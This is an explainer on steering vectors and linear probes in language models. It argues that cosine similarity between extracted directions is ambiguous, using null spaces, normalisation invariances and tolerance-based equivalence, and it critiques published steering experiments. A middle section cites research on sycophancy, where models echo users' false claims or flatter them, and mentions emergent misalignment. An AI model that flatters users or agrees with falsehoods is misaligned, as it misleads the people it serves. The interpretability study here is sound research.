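# Why the cosine between steering or probe directions is ambiguous, and how to make the comparison meaningful

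## Directions in a model's activations and what a cosine between them measures

A large language model computes with lists of numbers. It splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each layer it holds a vector of d numbers for every token. Researchers call this vector an activation and write it h. In Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, d is 4096. A layer does not replace the activation it receives. It computes two updates and adds them, so that, leaving out a normalising step,

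h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′),

where Attn (attention) brings in information from earlier tokens and MLP is a small network that works on one token at a time. The running sum that each layer reads and adds to is the residual stream. After the last layer the model converts the final token's activation into logits, one number for each token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

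A property of a text, such as the truth of a statement, often shifts a model's activation h in a roughly constant direction. A linear probe detects the property by taking the dot product of h with a weight vector w, and a high score wᵀh counts as a sign that the property is present. A steering vector v is used to change the model's output. During generation, researchers replace h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) recorded activations of LLaMA-2 models on simple statements of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]" and trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones. They then added the probe directions to the activations of false statements, which made the models more likely to label those statements as true.

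### Ways of extracting a direction

Most methods start from a contrast set, which is two groups of examples that differ in the property of interest. Five methods appear repeatedly in the literature.

- The difference of means, Δμ, is the mean activation over the examples with the property minus the mean over the examples without it.
- Logistic regression fits weights w so that the score wᵀh, squeezed into the range from 0 to 1, matches the labels as closely as possible. The fitted w is the direction.
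- The Fisher discriminant, Σ_W⁻¹Δμ, is the difference of means corrected for the way activations vary among examples with the same label.
- The first principal component is the direction of greatest variance, either among the activations themselves or among the differences between paired examples.
- Gradient descent can also train a vector directly. The researcher picks a target output and adjusts v in small steps until the model, with v added, gives that output a high probability.

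These methods can return different vectors even on clean data. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, consider an idealised contrast set in which every positive activation equals its paired negative activation plus one fixed vector. The difference of means recovers that vector exactly. The first principal component of the activations can be nearly orthogonal to it, because the activations may vary most along something unrelated to the behaviour.

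### Cosine similarity and the random baseline

The usual way to compare two directions u and v is their cosine similarity,

cos(u, v) = uᵀv / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

the product of the two vectors divided by their lengths. It equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. The lengths drop out. The square of the cosine also has a plain meaning: it is the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other. A cosine of 0.3 therefore corresponds to a share of 9 per cent.

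Two directions extracted from the same data for the same concept can have a low cosine just because the extraction methods differ. In a two-dimensional example, two equally large groups have means one unit apart along the first axis, and within each group both coordinates have standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.8. The difference of means is then (1, 0), the Fisher discriminant points along (1, −0.8), and the first principal component of all the activations points along roughly (1, 0.86). The difference of means has a cosine of 0.78 with the Fisher discriminant and 0.76 with the principal component, but the cosine between those two is only 0.19.

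In a real model, researchers judge a cosine against what chance would produce. Suppose u and v are independent random unit vectors in d dimensions. If we rotate the axes so that u lies along the first one, the cosine is the first coordinate of v. The squares of v's d coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each averages 1/d. The cosine therefore has mean zero, by symmetry, and standard deviation 1/√d, which is about 0.016 at d = 4096. An appendix to *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives its exact density, which is proportional to (1 − z²)^((d−3)/2). Only about 0.27 per cent of random pairs fall more than three standard deviations from zero. A cosine of 0.3 at d = 4096 is 19 standard deviations out, where the density is about 10⁻⁸⁴ of its value at zero. A cosine of 0.3 therefore looks large, even though the projection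 of one vector onto the other contains only 9 per cent of its squared length.

Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, compare cosines with a random baseline. Using models that generate both text and images, they extracted two vectors for each of eight concepts (such as emotion, age and size), one from text and one from images. In one of the models, the two vectors had cosines between 0.14 and 0.60 for five of the concepts, which they describe as far above the random baseline of ±0.03. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that even a cosine of 0.04, which one might call near-orthogonal, is about 2.9 standard deviations above chance in a model of width 5120.

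Exceeding this threshold rules out very little, however, because a model's activations are not spread evenly in all directions. Zeng and colleagues found that two randomly chosen activations of the same modality had a cosine of about 0.75 at the middle layers. Subtracting one group mean from another cancels whatever all the examples share, but directions from two contrast sets can still be similar because of some incidental feature of the data. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) attributes roughly a third of the apparent similarity between emotion directions in a speech model to the same speakers having recorded both emotions.

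The same experiment also provides an upper reference point for the cosine between two emotions. Two anger directions, each built from a separate half of the speakers, had a cosine of only 0.65. The cosine between anger and surprise was 0.60. Compared with random directions, 0.60 is very strong evidence of some similarity, but it is more useful to know that it is nearly as high as the cosine between anger directions from different speakers.

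### What researchers infer from high and low values

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) uses cosines to study sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with or flatter their users. It tests whether a model that echoes a user's false claim (sycophantic agreement) does the same thing internally as a model that agrees with a true one (genuine agreement). For each of these behaviours, and for sycophantic praise, the paper computes a difference of means on each of nine datasets and takes the main direction that the nine vectors share. It then compares the three directions by cosine at every layer of Qwen3-30B-Instruct. The cosine between sycophantic and genuine agreement was about 0.99 in the early layers, fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, and rose moderately from layer 30 onwards. The praise direction's cosine with each of the other two stayed below 0.2 at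 every layer.

Vennemeyer and colleagues inferred from the high cosine that the early layers carry a general signal of agreement, and from the low cosines that the later layers represent the behaviours separately. They note that a model may not use different directions independently, so they also steered with each one and found that the targeted behaviour changed a great deal while the others hardly changed. The steering result is stronger evidence for separate behaviours than the cosines, which would not have settled the question on their own.

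Researchers have no agreed scale for interpreting intermediate cosines. In the study of text and images, a cosine of 0.14 counts as alignment, while in the study of sycophancy anything under 0.2 counts as nearly orthogonal. Both descriptions are defensible, because a cosine of 0.14 is many standard deviations from chance, yet it means that only 2 per cent of one vector's squared length lies along the other. Neither description establishes whether the two vectors have the same effect on the model. Zeng and colleagues found only a moderate rank correlation (0.38) between the cosine of two vectors and how well steering transferred from one modality to the other.

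### When two directions count as the same

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) applies the statistical concept of identifiability to steering vectors. A quantity is non-identifiable if several candidates fit the available observations equally well. The paper defines a steering vector as identifiable only if no other vector, apart from its rescaled copies, produces the same distribution of outputs across all prompts and strengths. All the vectors that produce the same result under a stated test form an equivalence class. Positive rescaling leaves every cosine unchanged, but other members of the class can point in different directions, for example because they differ by a component that has no first-order effect on the output.

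How large the class is depends on the test, and researchers use at least three.

The strictest criterion is that the two steered models produce the same logit for every token in the vocabulary, for every prompt and at every steering strength.

A looser test checks whether two vectors produce output distributions that differ by no more than a set tolerance. Even at zero tolerance, this test is slightly looser than the logit test, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. With a positive tolerance, many more vectors pass. Closeness within a tolerance is not transitive, since u can be close enough to v, and v to w, while u and w are too far apart. The class therefore consists of all vectors within the tolerance of one chosen reference.

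The coarsest comparison uses a behavioural measure, such as the average score that a formality classifier gives to the responses. If the total variation distance between two steered models' response distributions (the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set of responses) is at most ε, their average scores on a scale from 0 to 1 differ by at most ε. But models with the same average score can have very different response distributions, because two sets of responses can be equally formal and have no sentence in common.

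Probes allow a similar ladder, from the same score on every activation down to the same label on every example.

Whether two steering vectors count as equivalent can depend on the test. Venkatesh and Kurapath added random perpendicular vectors of length 1 to steering vectors for five traits, including formality and politeness, and had classifiers score the outputs. The average difference was about 0.12 standard deviations for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.13 for Qwen2.5-3B, under the 0.2 that they treat as negligible. They also compared next-token logits, using perpendicular vectors as long as the steering vector. For formality in Qwen, steering moved the logits by a distance of 43.7 from the unsteered model, and the perpendicular addition moved them by a further 40.9. Venkatesh and Kurapath count this as support for equivalence, because a wholly random vector of the same length led to a larger gap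 (57.8). But the two vectors are clearly different by the logit test, so vectors described as "behaviourally the same" can still produce very different logits. The results do not show one pair passing one test and failing the other, because the added vectors had different lengths in the two experiments.

A cosine compares two vectors, each from an equivalence class of vectors that do the same job, but researchers usually use it to draw conclusions about the classes, such as that two concepts share a representation or that two methods have found different mechanisms. If the members of a class point in widely different directions, two of them can have a cosine near zero, and members of different classes can have a high cosine. The cosine is then correct for the two vectors compared, but another equally legitimate extraction method might have given a very different value.

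In practice, two steering vectors can apparently have similar effects even when the cosine between them is near zero. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, built vectors meant to make a model acknowledge a hint planted in its prompt. On all three models they studied, vectors trained by gradient descent had cosines of at most 0.04 in absolute value with the difference-of-means vectors, yet Nguyen and colleagues judge the effects on behaviour comparable. However, the cosines come from GPQA, a set of hard science questions, where the evidence for comparable effects is weak because the difference of means raised acknowledgement by only 6 percentage points in the most responsive model, with a margin of error of 9. On MMLU, a broader set of questions, all four of their construction methods raised it by 24 to 28 points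 in that model, which is much stronger evidence that the methods have similar effects.

Recommender systems provide an older and simpler example. Many of them learn a vector for each user and each item and predict a rating from the product of the two. If we triple the first coordinate of every user vector and divide the first coordinate of every item vector by three, no prediction changes. But two users at (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine was 0, are now at (3, 1) and (3, −1), with a cosine of 0.8. Tripling the second coordinate instead gives −0.8. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) concludes that cosines between learned embeddings can be arbitrary even where the products are unique, and attributes this to the freedom to rescale coordinates rather than to the cosine itself. A reply, *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026), agrees that the cosine is not at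 fault and argues that this freedom disappears if training keeps the embeddings at unit length. Unit length doesn't solve the problem for steering vectors, because the cosine already ignores length and the remaining members of the class still point in different directions.

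## Steering vectors with the same effect on the output

Steering vectors with the same effect can point in different directions because the output depends on some components of an activation much more than on others. Venkatesh and Kurapath make this precise in their Proposition 1, where they claim that for any steering vector v, infinitely many vectors that are not multiples of v produce the same outputs. Their main argument is correct for small steering strengths on a single prompt, but the proposition is considerably broader.

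### The first-order argument

Let o(h) be the logits that the later layers compute from an activation h. If h + αv is close to h, each logit changes by approximately a weighted sum of the changes in the d coordinates:

o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv.

J is the Jacobian. It has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each coordinate of h, and each entry is the rate at which one logit changes with one coordinate. Now suppose that a vector n satisfies Jn = 0. Then

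J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv,

so v and v + n change the logits equally, to first order. The same is true of v + βn for any number β, which already gives infinitely many vectors. They all point in different directions unless v is itself a multiple of n.

The vectors n with Jn = 0 make up the null space of J. Its dimension is d − r, where r, the rank of J, is the number of independent ways a change in the activation can change the logits. Venkatesh and Kurapath give a second argument, based on changes of coordinates, but it requires changing the model's weights and, as they acknowledge, does not apply to steering a fixed model.

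### An example in three dimensions

Suppose that activations have three coordinates and that the only two logits equal the first two coordinates. The null space of J is then the third axis. The vectors (1, 0, 3) and (1, 0, −3) have the same effect on the output, since both raise the first logit by 1 and leave the second unchanged. But their dot product is 1 − 9 = −8 and each has length √10, so their cosine is −0.8. The vectors (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3) have a cosine of 9/10 = 0.9, even though their effects are unrelated, since one raises only the first logit and the other only the second.

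The general formula is just as simple. If v and n are perpendicular unit vectors, the product of v + βn and v − βn is 1 − β², and both have length √(1 + β²). Their cosine is therefore

(1 − β²) / (1 + β²),

which is 1 at β = 0, 0 at β = 1 and −0.8 at β = 3, and approaches −1 as β grows. Two vectors with the same first-order effect can thus have any cosine above −1.

Exactly opposite null-space components are a worst case. When the null space has many dimensions, two components picked from it at random are nearly perpendicular, so the cosine between the two steering vectors is about 1/(1 + β²). At β = 3, the cosine is about 0.1, which most researchers would read as "unrelated".

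It helps to split each steering vector into a part in the null space and a part perpendicular to it. If the null-space part contains a share s of the squared length of both vectors, then

cosine = (1 − s) × (cosine of the parts that affect the output) + s × (cosine of the null-space parts).

In the example, s is 0.9. The first pair gives a cosine of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8, and the second gives 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. How misleading the cosine is depends on s, so the size of a real model's null space is important.

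### Whether a real model has an exact null space

Proposition 1 assumes that J has rank at least 1, so that steering can have some effect. The proof works only if the rank is also less than d, which none of the assumptions guarantees. In the three-dimensional example, J must have a null space because there are fewer logits than coordinates. Language models have more logits than coordinates. GPT-2, for instance, computes 50,257 logits from 768 coordinates, and a matrix with so many more rows than columns usually has no null space.

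The residual stream also makes it hard for a layer to remove a direction. A layer adds its update f(h) to the activation h, so a small change n in the input becomes n plus the resulting change in f(h). To remove n, the change in f(h) would have to be exactly −n. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) computed the Jacobian of every layer of three models on 1,000 text samples. In Llama-3.1-8B, the middle layers stretch some directions 100 to 1,000 times as much as others, and the early and late layers stretch some up to about a million times as much. Because these ratios are finite, no layer removes a direction completely, and neither does a sequence of such layers.

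After the last layer, the model normalises the activation and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix to produce the logits. Normalising discards the activation's length (apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero), so a change that only lengthens the final activation has no effect on the logits. Because the layers before this step don't remove any direction, some direction at the steered layer produces that change, to first order. So for any single prompt, J does have a null space of at least one dimension, and the first-order claim is right.

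But the null direction depends on the final activation, which differs from prompt to prompt. More generally, J depends on the prompt, while the steering vector is the same for every prompt, so v and v + n are equivalent on all prompts only if n lies in the null space of every prompt's Jacobian. For example, if one Jacobian sends only the third axis to zero and another sends only the second, their null spaces share only the zero vector.

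Venkatesh and Kurapath state this condition themselves. They argue that the null spaces coincide when all prompts probe the same output subspace, and they illustrate it with a case in which every prompt depends on the same 139 dimensions. However, they assume this overlap without measuring it.

Later tokens restrict the null space further. A change at one token can affect the logits at every later token through attention, and each later token adds rows to the Jacobian. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* averages such Jacobians over later positions and a thousand prompts to obtain one direction for each token in the vocabulary. These directions outnumber the dimensions of the residual stream, and the paper notes that they may span it. If they do, every direction has an effect on at least one prompt.

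A direction that the average Jacobian maps to zero may still affect individual prompts, because effects of opposite sign on different prompts cancel. The average of JᵀJ avoids this problem because nᵀE[JᵀJ]n is the average squared length of Jn, which is zero only if n has no first-order effect on any prompt, except possibly on prompts of probability zero. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) use the effective rank of this matrix, a count in which weak directions contribute less than strong ones. For a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, they estimate it at about 1,990 out of 2,304 dimensions. They could not compute the matrix directly, and the estimate comes from a curve fitted to four points. Its 95 per cent interval runs from 545 to 5,130, and the upper end is more than twice the number of dimensions in the layer. The estimate is therefore far from establishing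 that the null space is very large.

Venkatesh and Kurapath report null-space shares of 94 per cent for Llama and 86 per cent for Qwen, but they estimated these from how much activations vary, not from J. They collected activations over 200 prompts and counted the directions in which the activations varied by more than a threshold, finding 57 in one layer of Llama. That count would leave 98.6 per cent of the 4,096 dimensions, so the published 94 per cent does not follow from it. How much activations vary in a direction also does not determine how strongly later layers respond to it. If activations in the three-dimensional example varied only along the third axis, this method would count that axis as the only direction that matters, although it is the only one with no effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check their estimate against the Jacobian.

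### Equivalence within a tolerance

A real model usually has many directions with small effects on the output. When Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the Jacobians of all of Llama's layers together, the product had an effective rank of 6.7, compared with about 436 for the last layer alone. The low rank means that a few directions have much larger effects than the rest. It does not mean that the rest have no effect, so their conclusion that only about seven of the 4,096 input directions survive is too strong. The calculation also treats each token as if it had no context, which leaves out attention to earlier tokens, and for Llama it keeps at most 512 directions. Still, it is good evidence that effects on the output are very uneven.

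Uneven effects are enough for a weaker version of the proposition. Suppose that v and n are perpendicular unit vectors and that n changes the logits s times as much as v does. To first order, v + βn then differs from v by βs times the effect of v. If we tolerate a difference of t times that effect, every β up to t/s passes. With a tolerance of 5 per cent, the most extreme vectors that pass have these cosines:

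| Effect of n relative to v | Largest β that passes | Cosine between v + βn and v − βn |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 5% | 1 | 0.00 |
| 1% | 5 | −0.92 |

A steering vector has near-equivalents in very different directions whenever, on all the prompts of interest, some other direction n has a small effect compared with the tolerance. The cosine between the vector and a near-equivalent can reach zero as soon as the relative effect of n is as small as the tolerance, so an exact null space isn't necessary. A stricter tolerance gives a smaller class of near-equivalents and a more informative cosine, unless the null space is exact.

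How much more data can help also depends on whether the effect is exactly zero or just small. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that no number of observed outputs could determine the component of v in the null space, because the outputs contain no information about it. That is true when the effect is exactly zero. When the effect is small, the variance of the estimate is proportional to 1/(Ns²), where N is the number of observations with independent noise and s is the size of the effect. More data then reduce the error, but a direction with a hundredth of the effect needs 10,000 times as many observations for the same precision.

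### An exact case in models with LayerNorm

One family of equivalent steering vectors is exact on every prompt and at every strength. It exists in models that use LayerNorm, a step that rescales an activation before each attention and MLP update and again before the unembedding. For an activation x with mean m and variance σ² over its d coordinates,

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − m) / √(σ² + ε) + b,

where γ and b are learned vectors, ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate, and ε is the tiny constant mentioned above.

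Suppose we add the same number c to every coordinate of the residual stream. The mean also rises by c, so x − m and the variance do not change. The attention and MLP updates therefore stay the same in every later layer, and the residual stream carries the extra c until the LayerNorm before the unembedding subtracts it. If **1** is the vector whose coordinates all equal 1, then adding v or v + c**1** gives identical logits for any c. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) points out that the learned parameters cannot restore what this subtraction removes.

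Take v = (1, −1, 0, 0). Adding 2 to every coordinate gives (3, 1, 2, 2), and subtracting 2 gives (−1, −3, −2, −2). These two steering vectors are interchangeable in such a model, yet their cosine is −14/18, or about −0.78. Subtracting the mean of each vector's coordinates before computing the cosine removes the arbitrary constant, but this is only one dimension of ambiguity out of hundreds or thousands.

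It also doesn't help with most current open models. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Llama, Mistral and Qwen all use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square of the coordinates without subtracting the mean. RMSNorm, introduced in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), was designed to keep LayerNorm's invariance to rescaling but not its invariance to constant shifts. For example, adding 1 to both coordinates of the activation (1, −1) gives (2, 0). Without learned parameters, LayerNorm maps both activations to (1, −1), whereas RMSNorm leaves (1, −1) unchanged and maps (2, 0) to (1.41, 0). A constant shift in a Llama model can therefore change the output.

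### What changes at larger steering strengths

Everything except the LayerNorm case rests on the first-order approximation. Including the next term, the difference between steering with v + n and steering with v is

αJn + α²(B(v, n) + ½B(n, n)) + …,

where B contains the second derivatives of the logits. If Jn = 0 the first term vanishes, but the others need not, and they grow with the square of the strength. B(v, n) is the interaction between the two vectors, that is, how far adding n changes the model's response to v.

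Suppose we change the earlier example so that the logit equals h₁ + h₁h₃, and that the unsteered activation is zero. To first order the logit depends only on h₁, so (1, 0, 3) and (1, 0, −3) are equivalent. Adding α times each vector actually changes the logit by α + 3α² and α − 3α², respectively. At α = 0.01 these changes are 0.0103 and 0.0097, which many tests would not distinguish. At α = 0.5 they are 1.25 and −0.25, so one vector raises the logit and the other lowers it.

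Real models contain a second-order effect of this type. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2's unembedding matrix sends about a dozen of the 768 directions almost to zero. Some neurons in the last layer add to the residual stream almost exclusively in these directions. They still affect the output because they make the activation longer, so the final normalisation divides the whole activation by a larger number.

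If n is a unit vector in one of these directions, perpendicular to a (centred) activation of length L, adding αn divides the contribution of everything else to the logits by √(1 + α²/L²). This is a reduction of 0.5 per cent at α = L/10 and 29 per cent at α = L. The most likely token usually stays the same, but the model's confidence falls. To confirm the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activity with its average, with the normalisation either allowed to change or frozen. Freezing the normalisation made the effect on the model's loss much smaller for six of these neurons, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) describes a similar effect through RMSNorm, though other directions that the unembedding maps almost to zero had negligible effects.

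How large α can be before the approximation fails has to be measured. Venkatesh and Kurapath regard the error as negligible up to α = 3, because their trait scores stayed similar over that range. This is weak evidence, since very different logits can produce similar scores. The size of the intervention also depends on the length of v, not only on α. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gradually moved the activation after the first layer from one prompt's value to another's, and found wide regions in which the output hardly changed, separated by boundaries at which it changed sharply. Moving along a direction can therefore have almost no effect for some distance and then a large one, which the derivatives at the starting point would not predict.

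As the steering strength α grows, the next-token probabilities approach a limit that depends on the direction of the steering vector v but not on the prompt. Each layer normalises its input, so its updates stay bounded while αv keeps growing, and after the final normalisation only the direction of v is left. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives this limit.

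The limit has an awkward consequence for Proposition 1. Venkatesh and Kurapath's definition of equivalence covers every steering strength, so two equivalent vectors in a model with RMSNorm must also have the same limiting logits. If the unembedding matrix has no exact null space and none of the learned scales is zero, the vectors must then point in the same direction. Under the paper's strict definition, steering vectors in such a model are therefore identifiable up to positive rescaling. With LayerNorm, the same reasoning identifies them up to positive rescaling and the constant shifts.

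People don't steer at such strengths, so this does little to make the cosine less ambiguous in practice. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) varied the steering coefficient from 1 to 20 and found that the targeted trait usually peaked at low to moderate values, while coherence fell steadily. The ambiguity matters at usable strengths, where the tolerance version of the result is the relevant one.

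### Why behavioural tests admit many more vectors

A behavioural test typically compares a single average score, whereas a logit test compares tens of thousands of numbers for each prompt. To first order, steering changes that average by αgᵀv, where g is the gradient of the expected score with respect to the activation, averaged over prompts. Adding to v any vector perpendicular to g does not alter this change. Such vectors span d − 1 dimensions, or 4,095 of Llama's 4,096, even if J has no null space. In the three-dimensional example, if the score depends only on the first logit, the behavioural test cannot distinguish (1, 0, 3) from (1, 5, 0), although the second raises the other logit by 5.

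Most random vectors also come close to passing. Suppose v has a cosine of 0.3 with g. A random vector of the same length in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with g, so it changes the score only about 5 per cent as much as v does. It may still change many logits substantially.

The test can be even more permissive for steering vectors found by gradient descent. If training minimises a behavioural loss and has converged, the gradient of that loss is close to zero, so every small change to v passes to first order. The candidates are then distinguished by curvature, the rate at which the loss rises away from the minimum. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) formalises this with the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to v, and separates sharp directions, where the curvature is large, from flat ones, where it is small. A vector can move far in a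 flat direction with little change in the loss.

A null space is therefore only one possible explanation when adding a random perpendicular vector leaves a trait score almost unchanged. The score would also barely change in a model whose logits responded equally strongly to every direction, because a random vector in thousands of dimensions has almost no component along g.

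## What experiments show about interchangeable steering vectors

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested their claim mainly with trait scores, on the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. The traits were formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they built 50 pairs of prompts contrasting high and low levels of it, and used the difference of means at the middle layer as the steering vector v. Pre-trained classifiers scored the steered responses from 0 to 1. Formality and sentiment had dedicated classifiers, while a general-purpose model scored the other three traits by judging how well a label fitted the text.

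They compared two steering vectors using Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. (Cohen's d is unrelated to the dimension d.) Their threshold of 0.2 is a conventional limit for a negligible effect. The table gives their results for three comparisons with v. The first two add random perpendicular vectors to v and average the absolute effect sizes. The third replaces v with the first principal component of the activations.

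| Trait | Model | Effect size, 10 random additions | Effect size, 50 random additions | Cosine of v with the principal component | Effect size, principal component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | Llama | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Formality | Qwen | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Politeness | Llama | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Politeness | Qwen | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.10 | 0.27 | −0.54 | 0.19 |
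| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.08 | −0.11 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.09 | 0.19 | −0.32 | −0.10 |
| Agreeableness | Llama | 0.19 | 0.08 | −0.33 | −0.07 |
| Agreeableness | Qwen | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.24 | −0.02 |

Most of the effect sizes are below 0.2. Whether this is evidence of large equivalence classes depends on how different the vectors were and whether v itself had much effect.

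### Random perpendicular additions

The overall averages of about 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen come from ten random additions per trait, scored on 100 held-out prompts. The added vectors had length 1, but v was an ordinary difference of means, which can have any length. If v has length L and n is a perpendicular unit vector, the cosine between v and v + n is

L / √(L² + 1).

The cosine between the two vectors is 0.71 at L = 1, 0.95 at L = 3 and 0.995 at L = 10. At L = 10 the experiment would compare two almost identical vectors, so a small effect size would be unsurprising even if the model's Jacobian had no null space. The result is hard to interpret without knowing the length of v.

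The scores are also noisy. With 100 independent responses per vector, Cohen's d has a standard error of about √(2/100) = 0.14, so two vectors with the same average effect would produce an average absolute value of about 0.11. The noise may be somewhat smaller, because both vectors steered the same prompts. The observed averages are close to 0.11, which is consistent with equivalence, but the experiment could easily have missed a small difference. The 95 per cent interval for any single addition extends about 0.28 in each direction, which is more than the threshold of 0.2. An 80 per cent chance of confirming that two equivalent vectors differ by less than 0.2 would require roughly 430 responses per vector.

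As the number of additions grew from five to ten, the average for formality fell from 0.120 to 0.059 in Llama and rose from 0.052 to 0.151 in Qwen. These results don't really support Venkatesh and Kurapath's argument that the estimates converge over this range.

Venkatesh and Kurapath consider the test with 50 additions stronger, and conclude from it that equivalence is the dominant behaviour across the null space. However, they only required the 50 directions to be perpendicular to v and did not use J to choose them. The test therefore measures how the scores respond to a typical direction, whether or not it is in the null space. Three of the ten averages also exceed 0.2, which they describe as small effects, although their criterion was a negligible effect. For sentiment in Llama, the average is 0.27 with 50 additions and 0.10 with ten. The number of additions alone can hardly explain this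 gap, since the values from the ten additions had a standard deviation of only 0.04.

The more serious problem is that two vectors that barely steer would also pass, because Cohen's d compares the two sets of steered responses with each other, not with unsteered responses. Suppose one vector raises a score by 0.1 standard deviations and another lowers it by 0.05. The effect size is 0.15, so the vectors count as equivalent even though they push the score in opposite directions. If the first vector instead raises the score by two standard deviations, a difference of 0.15 is less than a tenth of the shift, and it is reasonable to call the vectors equivalent.

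Venkatesh and Kurapath's plots of the scores against α can in principle distinguish these cases. The curves for v and v + n stay close together. Both start at the unsteered baseline, because neither vector has any effect at α = 0, so their agreement is informative only where the curve for v has moved well away from that baseline.

### The difference of means and the principal component

The comparison with the principal component could provide much stronger evidence, because the cosines are far from 1. They range from −0.54 to +0.32, and the effect size stays below 0.27 in every case. Venkatesh and Kurapath single out sentiment in Llama, where the cosine is −0.54 and the effect size 0.19, as two vectors that point in nearly opposite directions and have equivalent effects. ("Nearly opposite" is an exaggeration, since the angle is 123 degrees.)

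The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, however, because the direction of greatest variance is a line and an algorithm can return either unit vector along it. The three negative cosines in the table indicate that Venkatesh and Kurapath did not choose each component's sign to agree with v. The minus signs have no significance, since reversing the component for Llama's sentiment, for example, would change the cosine from −0.54 to +0.54.

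Because the sign of the principal component p is arbitrary, a further check is to steer with −p, which would distinguish two equally effective vectors from two ineffective ones. To first order, −p shifts the score as much as p does, in the opposite direction. If v and p both raise sentiment by one standard deviation, then −p lowers it by one, and the effect size between v and −p is 2. If the effect sizes between v and p and between v and −p are both below 0.2, then neither v nor p can shift the score by more than 0.2 standard deviations.

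Without this check or an unsteered baseline, it's quite possible that both vectors were ineffective. Im and Li's idealised contrast set illustrates that the first principal component may reflect something unrelated to the trait. Steering with it would then hardly change the trait score, and neither would steering with a difference of means that had the same effect. The vectors may also have had different lengths, since standard software returns principal components at length 1. If so, using the same α for both does not compare them at the same strength unless they are rescaled.

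### The null-space estimate and the logit test

The estimated null spaces (94 per cent for Llama and 86 per cent for Qwen) reflect how much activations vary over 200 prompts, not J, so they do not fill this gap. Like Llama's figure, Qwen's is inconsistent with the published count, since 139 directions out of 2,048 leave 93.2 per cent. All six fractions that Venkatesh and Kurapath give for different layers and models match the result of dividing the count by 1,000, instead of by the number of dimensions, and subtracting from 1. For example, 1 − 57/1000 is 94.3 per cent and 1 − 139/1000 is 86.1 per cent.

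The corrected fractions would not be informative either. If each of the 200 prompts contributes one activation, the activations span at most 199 dimensions after their mean is subtracted, so this method must assign at least 95 per cent of Llama's dimensions and 90 per cent of Qwen's to the "null space", regardless of how the model uses them.

The logit test is more useful, because here the perpendicular vector n was as long as v. The cosine between v and v + n is then 0.71. For formality in Qwen, as mentioned earlier, adding n moved the logits almost as far as steering itself. Venkatesh and Kurapath base their case for equivalence on the ratio

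R = ‖ℓ(v) − ℓ(v + n)‖ / ‖ℓ(v) − ℓ(r)‖,

where ℓ gives the logits under steering and r is a random vector as long as v. In Qwen, R was between 0.67 and 0.73. They interpret any value below 1 as a sign that perpendicular additions preserve the output better than random vectors do.

But the two distances are not comparable. The numerator keeps v and adds something to it, while the denominator removes v and puts a random vector in its place. To first order, the numerator is α‖Jn‖ and the denominator is α‖Jv − Jr‖. If v, n and r all move the logits equally far, and in perpendicular directions, then

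R = 1/√(1 + 1) ≈ 0.71.

Qwen's ratios are thus close to what distance alone predicts. If r is exactly perpendicular to v, the same ratios would be 0.71 in a toy model whose logits equal the coordinates of the activation, so its Jacobian has no null space.

More generally, if n and r each move the logits q times as far as v does, R is q/√(1 + q²). This is below 1 for every q, so the test can hardly fail. An earlier version of the paper gives ratios from 0.49 (formality in Llama) to 0.90 (humour in Qwen), which correspond to q of about 0.56 and 2.1. On this reading, a random vector moved Qwen's logits about twice as far as the humour vector did, the opposite of what we would expect if most directions had no effect.

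The same version also compared the tokens predicted under v and v + n. The most likely next token was the same in 81 to 96 per cent of cases, and the ten most likely tokens overlapped by 86 to 96 per cent. This is better evidence that the two vectors are similar in practice, but it also needs a baseline, because steering may leave most next tokens unchanged.

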